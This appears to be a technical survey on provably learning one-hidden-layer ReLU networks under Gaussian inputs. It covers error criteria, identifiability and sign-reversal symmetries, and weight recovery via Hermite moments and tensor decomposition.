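# Learning guarantees for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks

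## The learning problem: noisy examples from a sum of ReLU units

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network is about the simplest kind of neural network. It feeds d input numbers to k units in parallel and outputs a weighted sum of their results. Each unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and returns it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Engineers train such networks, and far deeper ones, by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to the weights that reduce the error on a set of examples. This usually works, but nobody has a general proof that it must work.

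Learning theory simplifies the problem by assuming that the examples come from an unknown network of this kind, with some noise added. The question is whether an algorithm can provably find a good approximation to that network in a reasonable amount of time. In 2017 Adam Klivans posed this as an open problem for as few as three units with positive weights. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, solved it for any fixed number of units with positive weights. In October 2026 two papers gave algorithms for positive weights that run in time polynomial in all the relevant parameters: Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, and Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*. The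 problem is harder when the weights can be both positive and negative.

### The network and its inputs

In symbols, the network is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to k.

Here wᵢ is the d-dimensional hidden weight vector of unit i, wᵢ·x is its dot product with the input, aᵢ is the unit's output weight, and k is the width. A "positive" network has only non-negative output weights. The units have no constant term, so each one switches on or off at a hyperplane through the origin. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, allow a constant term, which makes the class of networks larger.

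Different weights can give the same f. For any c ≥ 0, max(0, ct) equals c·max(0, t), so the length of a hidden vector can move into the output weight without changing the function. For example, a unit with hidden vector (3, 4) and output weight 2 computes the same function as one with hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) and output weight 10, so a learner cannot distinguish them from any amount of data. Most papers therefore give every hidden vector length one, writing it as a direction uᵢ, and let aᵢ carry the size. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) instead moves the size of each output weight into the hidden vector, which makes every output weight +1 or −1. A minus sign cannot move in this way, because max(0, −t) and −max(0, t) are different functions. Rescaling therefore cannot turn a mixed network into a positive one, and positive networks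 are a smaller class.

The inputs are standard Gaussian, meaning that the d coordinates of x are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is the same in every direction, so u·x is a standard normal variable for any unit vector u. A single ReLU unit therefore has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and mean square 1/2, whatever its direction. Some assumption of this sort is hard to avoid, because Goel and colleagues proved that finding two ReLU units that fit the labels is NP-hard on arbitrary data, even when the labels contain no noise and a perfect fit exists. A later section discusses how closely real data resemble a Gaussian.

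### Labels and noise

Each input x comes with a label y. Under additive noise, y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ is independent of x and has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise-free case, σ = 0, is called "realizable". Papers often prove their theorem for this case and remark that additive noise changes little. Two examples are *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) and *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023).

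Zheng makes a weaker assumption, that the average label at each input equals f(x), or E[y | x] = f(x). The noise may then depend on the input, as it would if the label were a count whose spread grows with its mean. Zheng also assumes a bound on the squared noise averaged over all inputs, but not at each input.

In the agnostic model, the labels can be anything, and the learner has to compete with the best-fitting network in the class.

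Under either of the first two models the noise averages out against anything that one computes from x alone. Write σ² for the average squared noise. Then for every hypothesis h,

E(y − h(x))² = σ² + E(f(x) − h(x))².

The learner never sees f, but it can still rank hypotheses by how well they predict noisy labels, because the noise adds the same constant to every score.

### What counts as success

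The L2 error of a hypothesis h is the square root of E[(h(x) − f(x))²], where the expectation is over a fresh Gaussian input x. The squared error is the same quantity without the square root.

The usual standard of success is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives two numbers, ε and δ, and random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The δ allows for the chance that a random sample is unrepresentative. It is easy to reduce, so nearly all the difficulty is in achieving error ε. If a learner succeeds two times in three, one can run it repeatedly on fresh data and keep the hypothesis that does best on held-out examples. The number of runs grows only with log(1/δ), which is why many papers state their theorems with a success probability of 2/3 or 9/10.

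Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) set the following criterion for additive noise:

E(f(x) − h(x))² ≤ ε² (E f(x)² + σ²).

The bracketed term on the right is E y², the average squared label, so the error has to be a small fraction of the size of the labels.

Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where ReLU(t) is max(0, t). Its mean is 2/√(2π), about 0.80. Its mean square is 1 + 1/π, about 1.32, and its variance is 1 − 1/π, about 0.68. Always predicting 0.80 therefore gives a squared error of 0.68. Without noise, that meets the criterion only for ε of about 0.72 or more. The best linear prediction, 0.80 + x₁/2 + x₂/2, reduces the squared error to 0.18, which meets the criterion for ε of about 0.37 or more. For ε = 0.1 the squared error must be at most 0.013, so a hypothesis has to capture the kinks in the function as well as its overall slope. With noise of standard deviation 1, the limit on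 squared error rises to 0.023.

Li and colleagues use the constant prediction as their baseline. They say an algorithm "weakly learns" if its squared error is smaller than the variance of f by at least one over some polynomial in d. This requirement is very weak and is useful mainly for hardness results, since an algorithm that cannot meet it has learned essentially nothing.

### Fixing the scale

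Multiplying all the output weights by 1,000 also multiplies every error by 1,000, so a requirement such as "L2 error at most 0.1" means nothing until the size of f is fixed. One can measure error relative to the size of f, as above, or require the absolute values of the output weights to add up to at most 1 and use the L2 error directly.

For positive networks, the choice hardly matters. Let b be the sum of the output weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) note that the mean of f is b/√(2π) and that E f² is at most b²/2. A mean square is at least the square of the mean, so the L2 norm of f lies between 0.40b and 0.71b. The learner does not need to know b beforehand. It can average a constant number of labels to get an estimate B that probably lies between b and 3b, divide all the labels by B, learn the rescaled function, and multiply the result by B.

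With mixed signs, relative error breaks down, because units can cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example with three units:

f(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU((u + v)·x).

When u·x and v·x have the same sign, this is zero. When the signs differ, it equals the smaller of the two absolute values. If u and v are unit vectors 0.01 radians apart, the signs differ for about one input in 314, so a learner with a hundred noise-free examples will most likely see only zeros. It then cannot tell f from the zero function, but predicting zero has a relative error of 100%. For any larger sample, a small enough angle causes the same problem. The L2 norm of f is only about 0.0002, although the absolute values of its output weights add up to nearly 4. If we bound that sum and measure plain L2 error, predicting zero rightly counts as a good answer here.

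Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, face the same difficulty and instead bound the Lipschitz constant of f (its steepest slope). They add that this bound is unnecessary for positive networks, because without cancellation a network cannot be small on average and still have a tall spike near the origin.

The papers do not agree on a convention, so their values of ε need some care:

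| Paper | What the guarantee bounds | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) | squared error ≤ ε²(E f² + σ²) | relative |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | squared error ≤ ε | a bound R on the sum of absolute weights |
| Diakonikolas and Kane (2023) | L2 error ≤ ε | absolute output weights sum to at most 1 |
| Zheng (2026) | squared error ≤ ε | positive output weights sum to at most 1 |
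| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) | L2 error ≤ ε times the L2 size of f | relative |

A squared error of ε is an L2 error of √ε. Switching between the two measures changes only the exponent of a polynomial running time. It has a larger effect on an exponential running time, which goes from 2^(1/ε) when ε is the squared error to 2^(1/ε²) when ε is the L2 error.

### Proper learners and fully polynomial time

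A proper learner outputs a member of the class it is learning, here a network with at most k units and the right signs. An improper learner may output a function outside that class. An improper hypothesis is fine for prediction if it can be evaluated quickly, but the hypothesis of Diakonikolas and Kane takes time (dk/ε)^O(k) to evaluate on a single new input, where O(·) hides a constant factor in the exponent. An earlier improper learner, in *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2020), outputs a positive sum whose number of units grows faster than any polynomial in k.

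The 2026 algorithms are also improper, but only slightly. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) output a linear function plus a combination of at most k absolute values |vᵢ·x|, which can be written as a linear function plus at most 2k ReLU units. The hypothesis in Zheng's theorem for E[y | x] = f(x) is a positive ReLU network with at most k + min(k, d) units.

Requiring a proper hypothesis can make learning slower. For a single unit with arbitrary labels and inputs of length at most one, an earlier improper algorithm runs in time 2^O(1/ε) times a polynomial in d. Goel and colleagues proved, under a hardness assumption about finding dense subgraphs, that every proper algorithm for this problem needs 1/ε² in the exponent.

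"Fully polynomial time" means a running time bounded by a single polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. Two earlier algorithms do not meet this definition. The 2020 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues runs in time poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²), which is polynomial in d and 1/ε only when k is fixed. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and the hidden constant in the exponent set to 1, the second term is already 100^100, or 10^200. Another algorithm, which Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) list as prior work, is polynomial in d and k but exponential in a power of 1/ε, so it is fast only for coarse predictions.

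### Why data are not the obstacle

Learning a network with dk hidden weights does not require an enormous number of examples, so the difficulty is not a shortage of information. The argument uses a brute-force search over a grid of networks, and it is easiest to follow when the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1.

Under Gaussian inputs, the L2 distance between ReLU(u·x) and ReLU(v·x) is at most the distance between u and v. Changing every hidden direction by at most ε/2 and every output weight by at most ε/(2k) therefore changes the whole network by less than ε in L2 distance, so a finite grid of weights can include a network within ε of the true one. About (1 + 4/ε)^d points cover the possible hidden directions of one unit to within ε/2, and k units require the k-th power of that number. The output weights contribute a further factor of roughly (2k/ε)^k, which gives about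 (1/ε)^O(dk) candidate networks in total, up to factors of k inside the base.

The learner scores each candidate by its average squared error on the same set of examples and keeps the best. All the scores have to be roughly right at once. The chance that any one score is badly off shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the analysis by Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020), this step takes on the order of k⁴/ε⁴ examples times that logarithm, which is about dk·log(1/ε), again up to factors of k inside the log. The sample size is therefore polynomial in d, k and 1/ε.

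The running time grows with the number of candidates, because the learner has to visit every one. For d = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the natural logarithm of that number is about 3,800, which is manageable as a factor in the sample size, but the number itself has more than 1,600 digits. Even with d = 10 and k = 2, there are over 10^32 choices of hidden directions, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need several quadrillion years.

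The same gap appears when the inputs are not Gaussian. For inputs of length at most one and labels between −k and k, the number of examples Goel and colleagues need is proportional to k⁴/ε², regardless of d. Their search guesses whether each unit is on or off for each example. Each complete guess leaves a convex problem that standard methods solve quickly, but with m examples there are 2^(km) guesses.

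The remaining computational question is whether an algorithm can find a good network from the examples without going through the list. Chen, Klivans and Meka wrote in 2020 that, before their work, no known algorithm could do this for general one-hidden-layer networks under Gaussian inputs in time less than exponential in d, even with the width and accuracy held constant.

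## Recovering the weights versus predicting well

So far, success has meant predicting well. Another goal is to recover the network's hidden directions and output weights. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, distinguish the two goals and point out that recovery is harder and implies good prediction. The reverse does not hold, because a network with quite different weights can predict almost perfectly.

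The order of the units is arbitrary, so comparing two networks requires pairing up their units. If a unit with direction u and output weight a is paired with a unit with direction u′ and output weight a′, their mismatch is ‖u − u′‖ + |a − a′|. The parameter distance between the networks is the largest mismatch in any pair, under the pairing that makes this largest mismatch smallest. Parameter recovery to accuracy η means finding a network within parameter distance η of the true one.

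### Close weights give close predictions

The values max(0, s) and max(0, t) differ by at most |s − t|. If s = u·x and t = v·x, then s − t = (u − v)·x is normal with standard deviation ‖u − v‖, so the L2 distance between the two units is at most ‖u − v‖. Zheng improves this bound to ‖u − v‖/√2 by pairing each input x with −x. The squared differences at x and −x add up to at most (s − t)², while the first argument only bounds each of them by (s − t)².

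The errors of the units add up across a network. If the absolute output weights sum to at most 1, two k-unit networks at parameter distance η are within (k + 1)η/√2 of each other in L2 distance. For ten units and η = 0.01, this bound is about 0.08.

*How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?* (Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs, 2019) studies the converse, under the name "inverse stability". This is the property that if two networks compute nearly the same function, the second can be rewritten, without changing the function it computes, so that its weights are close to those of the first. The property fails in general. The definition allows rewriting because even two networks that compute exactly the same function can have quite different weights.

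### Three units and their negatives

Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), u₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

They sum to zero. Let f be the sum of the three ReLU units with these directions, and let g be the sum of the three units with directions −u₁, −u₂ and −u₃. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2,

f(x) = ½(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·x + ½(|u₁·x| + |u₂·x| + |u₃·x|).

The first term is zero. The second does not change when the vectors change sign, so f and g are the same function. For example, both equal 1 at x = (1, 0). The first unit of f contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, while the first unit of g contributes 0 and the others contribute 1/2 each.

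The six vectors form a regular hexagon, with those of f and g alternating. Each vector of f is therefore at distance 1 from its nearest neighbours in g, and the parameter distance between the networks is 1. No amount of data, with or without noise, is enough to distinguish the two networks. All their output weights are positive, so requiring positive output weights does not remove the problem.

Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, reversing the hidden directions of some units subtracts the linear function Σ aᵢuᵢ·x from the network, where the sum runs over the reversed units. The network therefore computes the same function exactly when Σ aᵢuᵢ = 0. Awasthi and colleagues show that for any linearly dependent hidden vectors, there are output weights, possibly of both signs, that make this sum zero.

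### When the function determines the weights

A network is "identifiable" if its function determines its weights, apart from the order of the units and their scaling. The previous section fixed the scaling by giving every hidden vector length one.

The graph of f has a crease along each hyperplane uᵢ·x = 0, where unit i switches on or off. If no two hidden vectors are parallel or opposite, each crease belongs to a single unit. The position of the crease gives the direction uᵢ up to sign, and the change in slope across it gives aᵢ. The crease does not show which side the unit is active on, since aᵢReLU(uᵢ·x) and aᵢReLU(−uᵢ·x) bend by the same amount. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if no two hidden vectors are parallel and no output weight is zero, the function determines everything except these signs. Their theorem also covers units with constant terms.

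The linear part of f helps determine the signs. Under Gaussian inputs, the average of y times x is ½Σ aᵢuᵢ, and the correct signs must reproduce this average. If the hidden vectors are linearly independent, only one choice of signs does. In the 120-degree example, the average is zero and both networks reproduce it.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that, apart from immediate redundancies, this sign reversal is the only way two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks can compute the same function. He also gives a three-unit example whose weights are not unique, although it meets the conditions of an earlier lemma that implies they are. Its hidden vectors are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which again sum to zero. Reversing all three changes the function only by a constant, so adjusting the network's output constant restores the original function.

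Such coincidences are rare. Ramakrishnan shows that weights without any extra ambiguity are dense, so an arbitrarily small change to any network can produce one that is identifiable. But identifiability helps little when data is finite. If the three units at 120 degrees have output weights of 1, 1 and 1.01, the network is identifiable, yet reversing all three directions changes its function by only 0.01 in L2 distance. Awasthi and colleagues warn that identifiability need not imply any finite bound on the number of examples needed.

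### Two units that act like one

Let u and v be unit vectors a small angle θ apart, and compare

f(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) with g(x) = ReLU((u + v)·x).

The difference f − g is the three-unit function of Diakonikolas and Kane from the previous section. It equals the smaller of |u·x| and |v·x| where u·x and v·x have opposite signs, and zero elsewhere.

To find its mean square, project x onto the plane of u and v. The projection has a uniformly random angle and a length r with E r² = 2. The signs differ in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. At an angle t from the nearer edge of a wedge, the difference is r·sin t, and t runs from 0 to θ/2 from each of the four edges. Therefore

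E(f − g)² = 2 · (1/2π) · 4∫ sin² t dt = (θ − sin θ)/π ≈ θ³/(6π),

where the integral runs from 0 to θ/2. One factor of θ comes from the small chance of landing in a wedge, and two come from squaring a difference that is itself of order θ.

At θ = 0.1, or about 6 degrees, the mean squared difference is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the L2 distance is 0.007. The mean square of f is about 2, so the merged network has a relative L2 error of about half a percent, which is usually good enough for prediction.

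The weights, however, look quite different. The merged network g has one unit with output weight close to 2, while f has two units with output weight 1. If we add a unit with output weight zero to g so that the units can be paired, the parameter distance is about 1. The distance drops to about 0.05 if we instead write g as two identical units with output weights close to 1. Both versions compute g exactly, because the total output weight can be split in any proportion between units with the same direction. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) calls units with proportional weights and constant terms "twins" and proves that they always prevent identifiability when the weights are unrestricted.

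Suppose a statistician knows both networks, f and g, exactly and only has to decide which one produced the labels, which carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The best test picks the network with the smaller total squared error. With n examples, its chance of being wrong is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √n·D/(2σ), where D is the L2 distance between the networks. Telling f from g with a 5% chance of error therefore takes n ≈ 10.8σ²/D² examples, or about 200σ²/θ³.

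With σ = 1, that is about 200,000 examples at θ = 0.1 and 200 million at θ = 0.01. A learner that does not know the two candidates in advance needs at least as many. The task is much easier without noise, because a single example inside a wedge is enough to tell the candidates apart, and at θ = 0.1 about one input in 31 falls inside a wedge.

Mixed signs allow far larger discrepancies. Berner and colleagues give a family of two-unit networks in which the units nearly cancel. In one of these networks, the output weights are about 100 and −100 after the hidden vectors are scaled to length one, yet the function stays between −0.1 and 0.1 when every input coordinate is between −1 and 1. Large weights cannot go undetected in this way in a positive network, because the average label determines their sum.

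Berner and colleagues prove a form of inverse stability, but they have to measure closeness by the largest difference in slope anywhere and exclude parallel and opposite hidden vectors. Slopes help because, in the merging example, the slopes of f and g differ by a vector of length 1 inside the wedges, however thin the wedges are. Random examples seldom land in the wedges, but someone who can choose the inputs can search for the creases directly. The model-extraction methods surveyed in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) reconstruct a network's weights this way.

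### Assumptions that make recovery possible

A recovery theorem has to rule out these cases or let the number of examples grow as a network approaches them. The usual assumptions are that the hidden vectors are linearly independent and not too close together, and that no output weight is too close to zero. If a unit's output weight is zero, its hidden vector has no effect on the network's output, so examples cannot determine it.

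The condition number measures how close the vectors are to being linearly dependent. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the hidden weight matrix. These singular values are the lengths of the longest and shortest combinations Σ cᵢuᵢ whose coefficient vector c has length one. The condition number is 1 for perpendicular unit vectors. For two unit vectors u and v at a small angle θ, it is about 2/θ, or 20 at θ = 0.1, because u − v is short. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, it is infinite because they sum to zero.

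The condition number can be large even when the vectors are well separated. Lifting each of the three vectors out of the plane by 0.01 and rescaling it to length one makes them linearly independent and leaves them almost 120 degrees apart, but the condition number is about 71. Reversing all three vectors changes the function by 0.03x₃, where x₃ is the coordinate perpendicular to the plane. With σ = 1, the statistician would need about 12,000 examples to detect this change.

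Under such assumptions, the weights can be recovered in polynomial time. Awasthi and colleagues decompose tensors of averaged labels to recover every weight to accuracy ε when the hidden vectors are linearly independent. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε, the inverse of the smallest singular value, and a bound on the size of the weights and the inverse output weights. The theorem covers output weights of both signs. A year earlier, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) had written that such an algorithm was known only for networks with positive output weights.

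Linear independence also limits the width to k ≤ d. Awasthi and colleagues relax this limit for hidden vectors with a small random perturbation. In 100 dimensions, one version of their result allows almost 5,000 units, but it recovers the hidden directions only up to sign.

Their networks also have constant terms, which make the weights harder to recover. A unit with a large positive constant is on for practically every input and so behaves like a linear function. If there are several such units, the data determine only their sum.

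### Why prediction needs none of them

If two networks are hard to tell apart from random examples because their functions are close, either one will do for prediction. The grid search in the previous section therefore made no assumption about the angles between the hidden vectors.

Efficient algorithms can use the same freedom. Chen and Narayanan (2024), in *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, write the network as a linear function plus a weighted sum of absolute values |uᵢ·x|, and group nearby hidden directions into clusters. They prove that one direction per cluster, carrying the cluster's total weight, is enough for small L2 error, so the algorithm doesn't need to determine how many units a cluster contains. It can also drop a cluster whose weights nearly cancel.

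Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) likewise use one estimated direction to represent several hidden ones, and they ignore units with very small output weights. They also don't need the signs of the directions, because they estimate the linear part of f from the average of y times x and fit absolute values to the rest. On the 120-degree example, this gives the right function without deciding between the two networks.

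Zheng's algorithm partly recovers the weights of a positive network without any separation or conditioning assumption. Given a weight threshold τ and a radius r below 0.1, it returns at most k directions. Up to sign, every unit with output weight at least τ lies within r of one of them, and each returned direction lies within r/3 of a real unit. The algorithm's complexity is polynomial in d, k, 1/τ and 1/r. This guarantee is weaker than parameter recovery because the list need not give the number of units or their signs. For example, two units 0.05 radians apart may share one entry if r is 0.09, but not if r is 0.01.

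Even a proper learner need not recover the weights, because two networks in the same class can be close as functions and have very different parameters (Diakonikolas et al., 2020).

### When the weights themselves matter

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) names two purposes that require the weights: interpreting trained networks and comparing them. Someone interpreting a network may treat each hidden direction as a feature it detects. In the 120-degree example, one network has a unit that responds when the first coordinate is positive, and the other has a unit that responds when it is negative. The networks behave identically, though these descriptions seem contradictory. In the merging example, the predictions are almost the same whether there is one feature or two.

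Someone interpreting a trained model usually has its weights already. The difficulty is knowing whether a feature reflects what the network computes or only one of several ways to write the same computation. Removing redundant units does not always settle this. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that almost every architecture, including deep ones, has a sizeable region of identifiable weights. It also constructs networks from which no unit can be removed, but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function.

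## How averages of the labels reveal the hidden directions

Algorithms that recover the weights usually start by multiplying each label y by some fixed function of its input x and averaging the result over the examples. The two averages used so far, of y and of y times x, give only the sum of the output weights and the vector ½Σ aᵢuᵢ, which mixes all the directions. Polynomials of higher degree can separate the directions, and Hermite polynomials are the convenient choice for Gaussian inputs.

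### Hermite polynomials and tensors

In one variable t, the first five Hermite polynomials are

He₀ = 1, He₁ = t, He₂ = t² − 1, He₃ = t³ − 3t, He₄ = t⁴ − 6t² + 3.

Each later polynomial follows from the two before it by the rule He_{m+1} = t·He_m − m·He_{m−1}. The lower-order terms make the polynomials uncorrelated for a standard normal variable G, meaning that the average of He_m(G)He_n(G) is zero whenever m and n differ. The mean square of He_m(G) is m!, so the normalised polynomial h_m = He_m/√(m!) has mean square 1. Any function of G with a finite mean square is a sum of terms c_m h_m(G), where c_m is the average of the function times h_m(G).

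When the input x has d coordinates, the Hermite tensor H_m(x) takes the place of h_m. A tensor of order m is an array of numbers with m indices, each running from 1 to d, so a vector has order 1 and a matrix has order 2. For a vector u, each entry of the tensor u^⊗m is the product of m coordinates of u, one for each index, so u^⊗2 is the matrix uuᵀ. H_m(x) is x^⊗m plus terms of lower degree in x, all divided by √(m!). For example, H₁(x) = x and H₂(x) = (xxᵀ − I)/√2, where I is the identity matrix.

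### What one ReLU unit contributes

Diakonikolas and Kane find the coefficients of a ReLU by integrating by parts twice. If φ is the normal density, the derivative of He_{m−1}·φ is −He_m·φ. Each integration therefore differentiates the ReLU once and lowers the degree of the polynomial by one. The slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is constant elsewhere, so its second derivative is a unit spike at zero. After two steps, only the value of He_{m−2}·φ at the spike remains:

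E[ReLU(G) He_m(G)] = He_{m−2}(0)/√(2π), for m ≥ 2.

Odd Hermite polynomials are zero at zero, so c_m = 0 for every odd m above 1. This also follows from ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, whose odd part is just t/2. The even coefficients are c₂ ≈ 0.282, c₄ ≈ −0.081 and c₆ ≈ 0.045, and their magnitudes shrink in proportion to m^(−5/4).

The squared coefficients add up to 1/2, the mean square of one unit. Degrees 0, 1 and 2 account for 97.7% of this. The example below shows that these degrees are not enough to find the hidden directions in general, so recovery has to use the higher degrees, which account for the remaining 2.3%.

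In d dimensions, the same coefficients appear:

E[ReLU(u·x) H_m(x)] = c_m u^⊗m.

To see why, we can rotate the coordinates so that u is the first axis. The unit then depends only on x₁. Each entry of H_m(x) is, up to a constant, a product of one-variable Hermite polynomials in separate coordinates, so any entry that involves a coordinate other than x₁ averages to zero. Only the entry with every index equal to 1 remains, and its average is c_m.

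Adding up the units gives the Hermite moment of the network:

E[y H_m(x)] = c_m Σ aᵢuᵢ^⊗m.

Additive noise averages out here too, but it makes averages over a finite sample less accurate. In Diakonikolas and Kane's bound, the number of examples grows with the squared size of the labels, including the noise.

The odd moments above degree 1 are zero, and (−u)^⊗m = u^⊗m for even m, so only the degree-1 moment depends on the signs of the directions.

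### Degree two finds the plane but not the directions

At degree 2, the formula becomes

E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = (1/√(2π)) Σ aᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ.

Take two units in three dimensions, with directions u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and output weights of 1. Leaving out the factor 1/√(2π), the matrix M = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ has rows (1.36, 0.48, 0), (0.48, 0.64, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1.6, 0.4 and 0, with eigenvectors

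p = (2, 1, 0)/√5, q = (1, −2, 0)/√5, and (0, 0, 1).

The last eigenvector is perpendicular to both hidden directions, and p and q span the plane containing u₁ and u₂. Within that plane, p bisects the angle between u₁ and u₂, and q is perpendicular to p, so neither is a hidden direction. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues are perpendicular, so they can match the hidden directions only if those are perpendicular too.

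M alone cannot determine the network, because 1.6 ReLU(p·x) + 0.4 ReLU(q·x) has exactly the same matrix but computes a different function. The degree-1 moment distinguishes the two networks here, but degrees 1 and 2 together are not enough in general. A network with k linearly independent directions has k² unknowns within their span (k − 1 for each direction and one for each output weight). Degrees 1 and 2 give only k + k(k + 1)/2 numbers, which is too few once k reaches 4.

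The degree-4 moment also differs between the two networks. Along p, the sum Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·p)⁴ is 1.28 for the original network and 1.6 for the other.

When the output weights are positive, the column space of M is always the full span of the hidden directions, because vᵀMv = Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·v)² is zero only if v is perpendicular to all of them. If the weights have mixed signs, the terms can cancel, and some networks have zero moments at every low degree above 0.

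### Why tensors of order three or four have unique parts

Suppose we know both M = Σ aᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and the order-4 tensor Σ aᵢuᵢ^⊗4, and the uᵢ are linearly independent. Pick a vector g, multiply the tensor by g along two of its four indices, and sum over those indices. This "contraction" leaves the matrix

M_g = Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·g)² uᵢuᵢᵀ.

M_g is a weighted sum of the same matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ as M, with different weights. Let M⁺ be the pseudoinverse of M, which inverts M on the span of the hidden directions. M⁺ sends uᵢ to a vector that has dot product 1/aᵢ with uᵢ and zero with the other directions. M_g then sends that vector to (uᵢ·g)²uᵢ. Each hidden direction is therefore an eigenvector of M_g M⁺, with eigenvalue (uᵢ·g)². For a random g, these eigenvalues are all different, so the eigenvectors are unique apart from their length and sign.

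In the example, take g = (1, 0, 0), so the eigenvalues of M_g M⁺ should be 1 and 0.36. Restricted to the plane, M_g has rows (1.1296, 0.1728) and (0.1728, 0.2304), and M_g M⁺ has rows (1, −0.48) and (0, 0.36). The eigenvectors of this product are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the two hidden directions. They need not be perpendicular, unlike the eigenvectors of M, because M_g M⁺ is not symmetric.

This is a version of Jennrich's algorithm (1970). The usual version forms both matrices from random contractions of one order-3 tensor. The survey *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) points out that the proof that the algorithm works also proves uniqueness. Any other linearly independent vectors that produced the same tensor would have to be eigenvectors of the same matrix.

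The algorithm also works for tensors of the form Σ aᵢ⊗bᵢ⊗cᵢ, where the three vectors in each term may differ. The aᵢ must be linearly independent, and so must the bᵢ, but the cᵢ only need to be pairwise non-parallel. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz--Petrov Generalization* (2026) extends efficient decomposition to Joseph Kruskal's weaker condition, which can hold even when none of the three sets is linearly independent.

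Real data give only an estimate of the tensor. Awasthi and colleagues therefore use an error-tolerant version of the algorithm, which recovers each term to accuracy ε if the error in every entry is small enough. The permitted error is a polynomial in ε divided by a polynomial in the tensor's dimensions, the condition number and 1/δ, where δ measures how far any two of the cᵢ are from being parallel. Most recovery theorems depend on the condition number in this way.

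### Theorems that recover the weights

*Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) uses tensor decomposition to train networks with one hidden layer. The inputs need not be Gaussian, but the learner must know their density p(x). The method replaces the Hermite tensor with (−1)^m times the m-th derivative of p, divided by p. For Gaussian inputs, this is the Hermite tensor without its factor 1/√(m!). The order-3 version gives a weighted sum of wᵢ^⊗3, and decomposing this sum yields the hidden directions. A Fourier method then estimates the constant terms, and linear regression gives the output weights.

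Their theorem assumes linearly independent hidden vectors. For Gaussian inputs, the main part of their bound on the number of examples needed for L2 error ε is

(k d³/ε²) · s_max²/s_min⁶,

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the hidden weight matrix. For two unit vectors at a small angle θ, the last factor is about 16/θ⁶, or 16 million at θ = 0.1.

The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks. It requires an activation function that satisfies σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), as a sigmoid does, and whose third derivative does not average to zero. A ReLU without a constant term fails the second requirement because its degree-3 moment is zero.

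Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, get round this by contracting the degree-4 moment with one random vector, which leaves an order-3 tensor. They use the degree-2 matrix to find the k-dimensional span of the hidden vectors, then estimate the tensor only within that span, where it has k³ entries instead of d³. This reduces the dependence on the dimension from d³ to d, up to logarithms. When the hidden vectors are linearly independent and the labels have no noise, they need d/ε² examples times a polynomial in k, the condition number κ and log d. The relative error in the hidden weight matrix is then at most ε times a polynomial in k and κ. The algorithm absorbs the size of each output weight into its hidden vector, so only the signs of the output weights remain, and it recovers these exactly.

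To reach high accuracy with fewer examples, Zhong and colleagues use the tensor estimate as a starting point for gradient descent. The number of examples then grows only with log(1/ε), but this theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. The guarantee also depends on a second measure of conditioning, the product of all k singular values divided by the k-th power of the smallest. This can be exponential in k even when κ is only 2. For example, it equals 2^(k−1) if one singular value is 1 and the others are 2.

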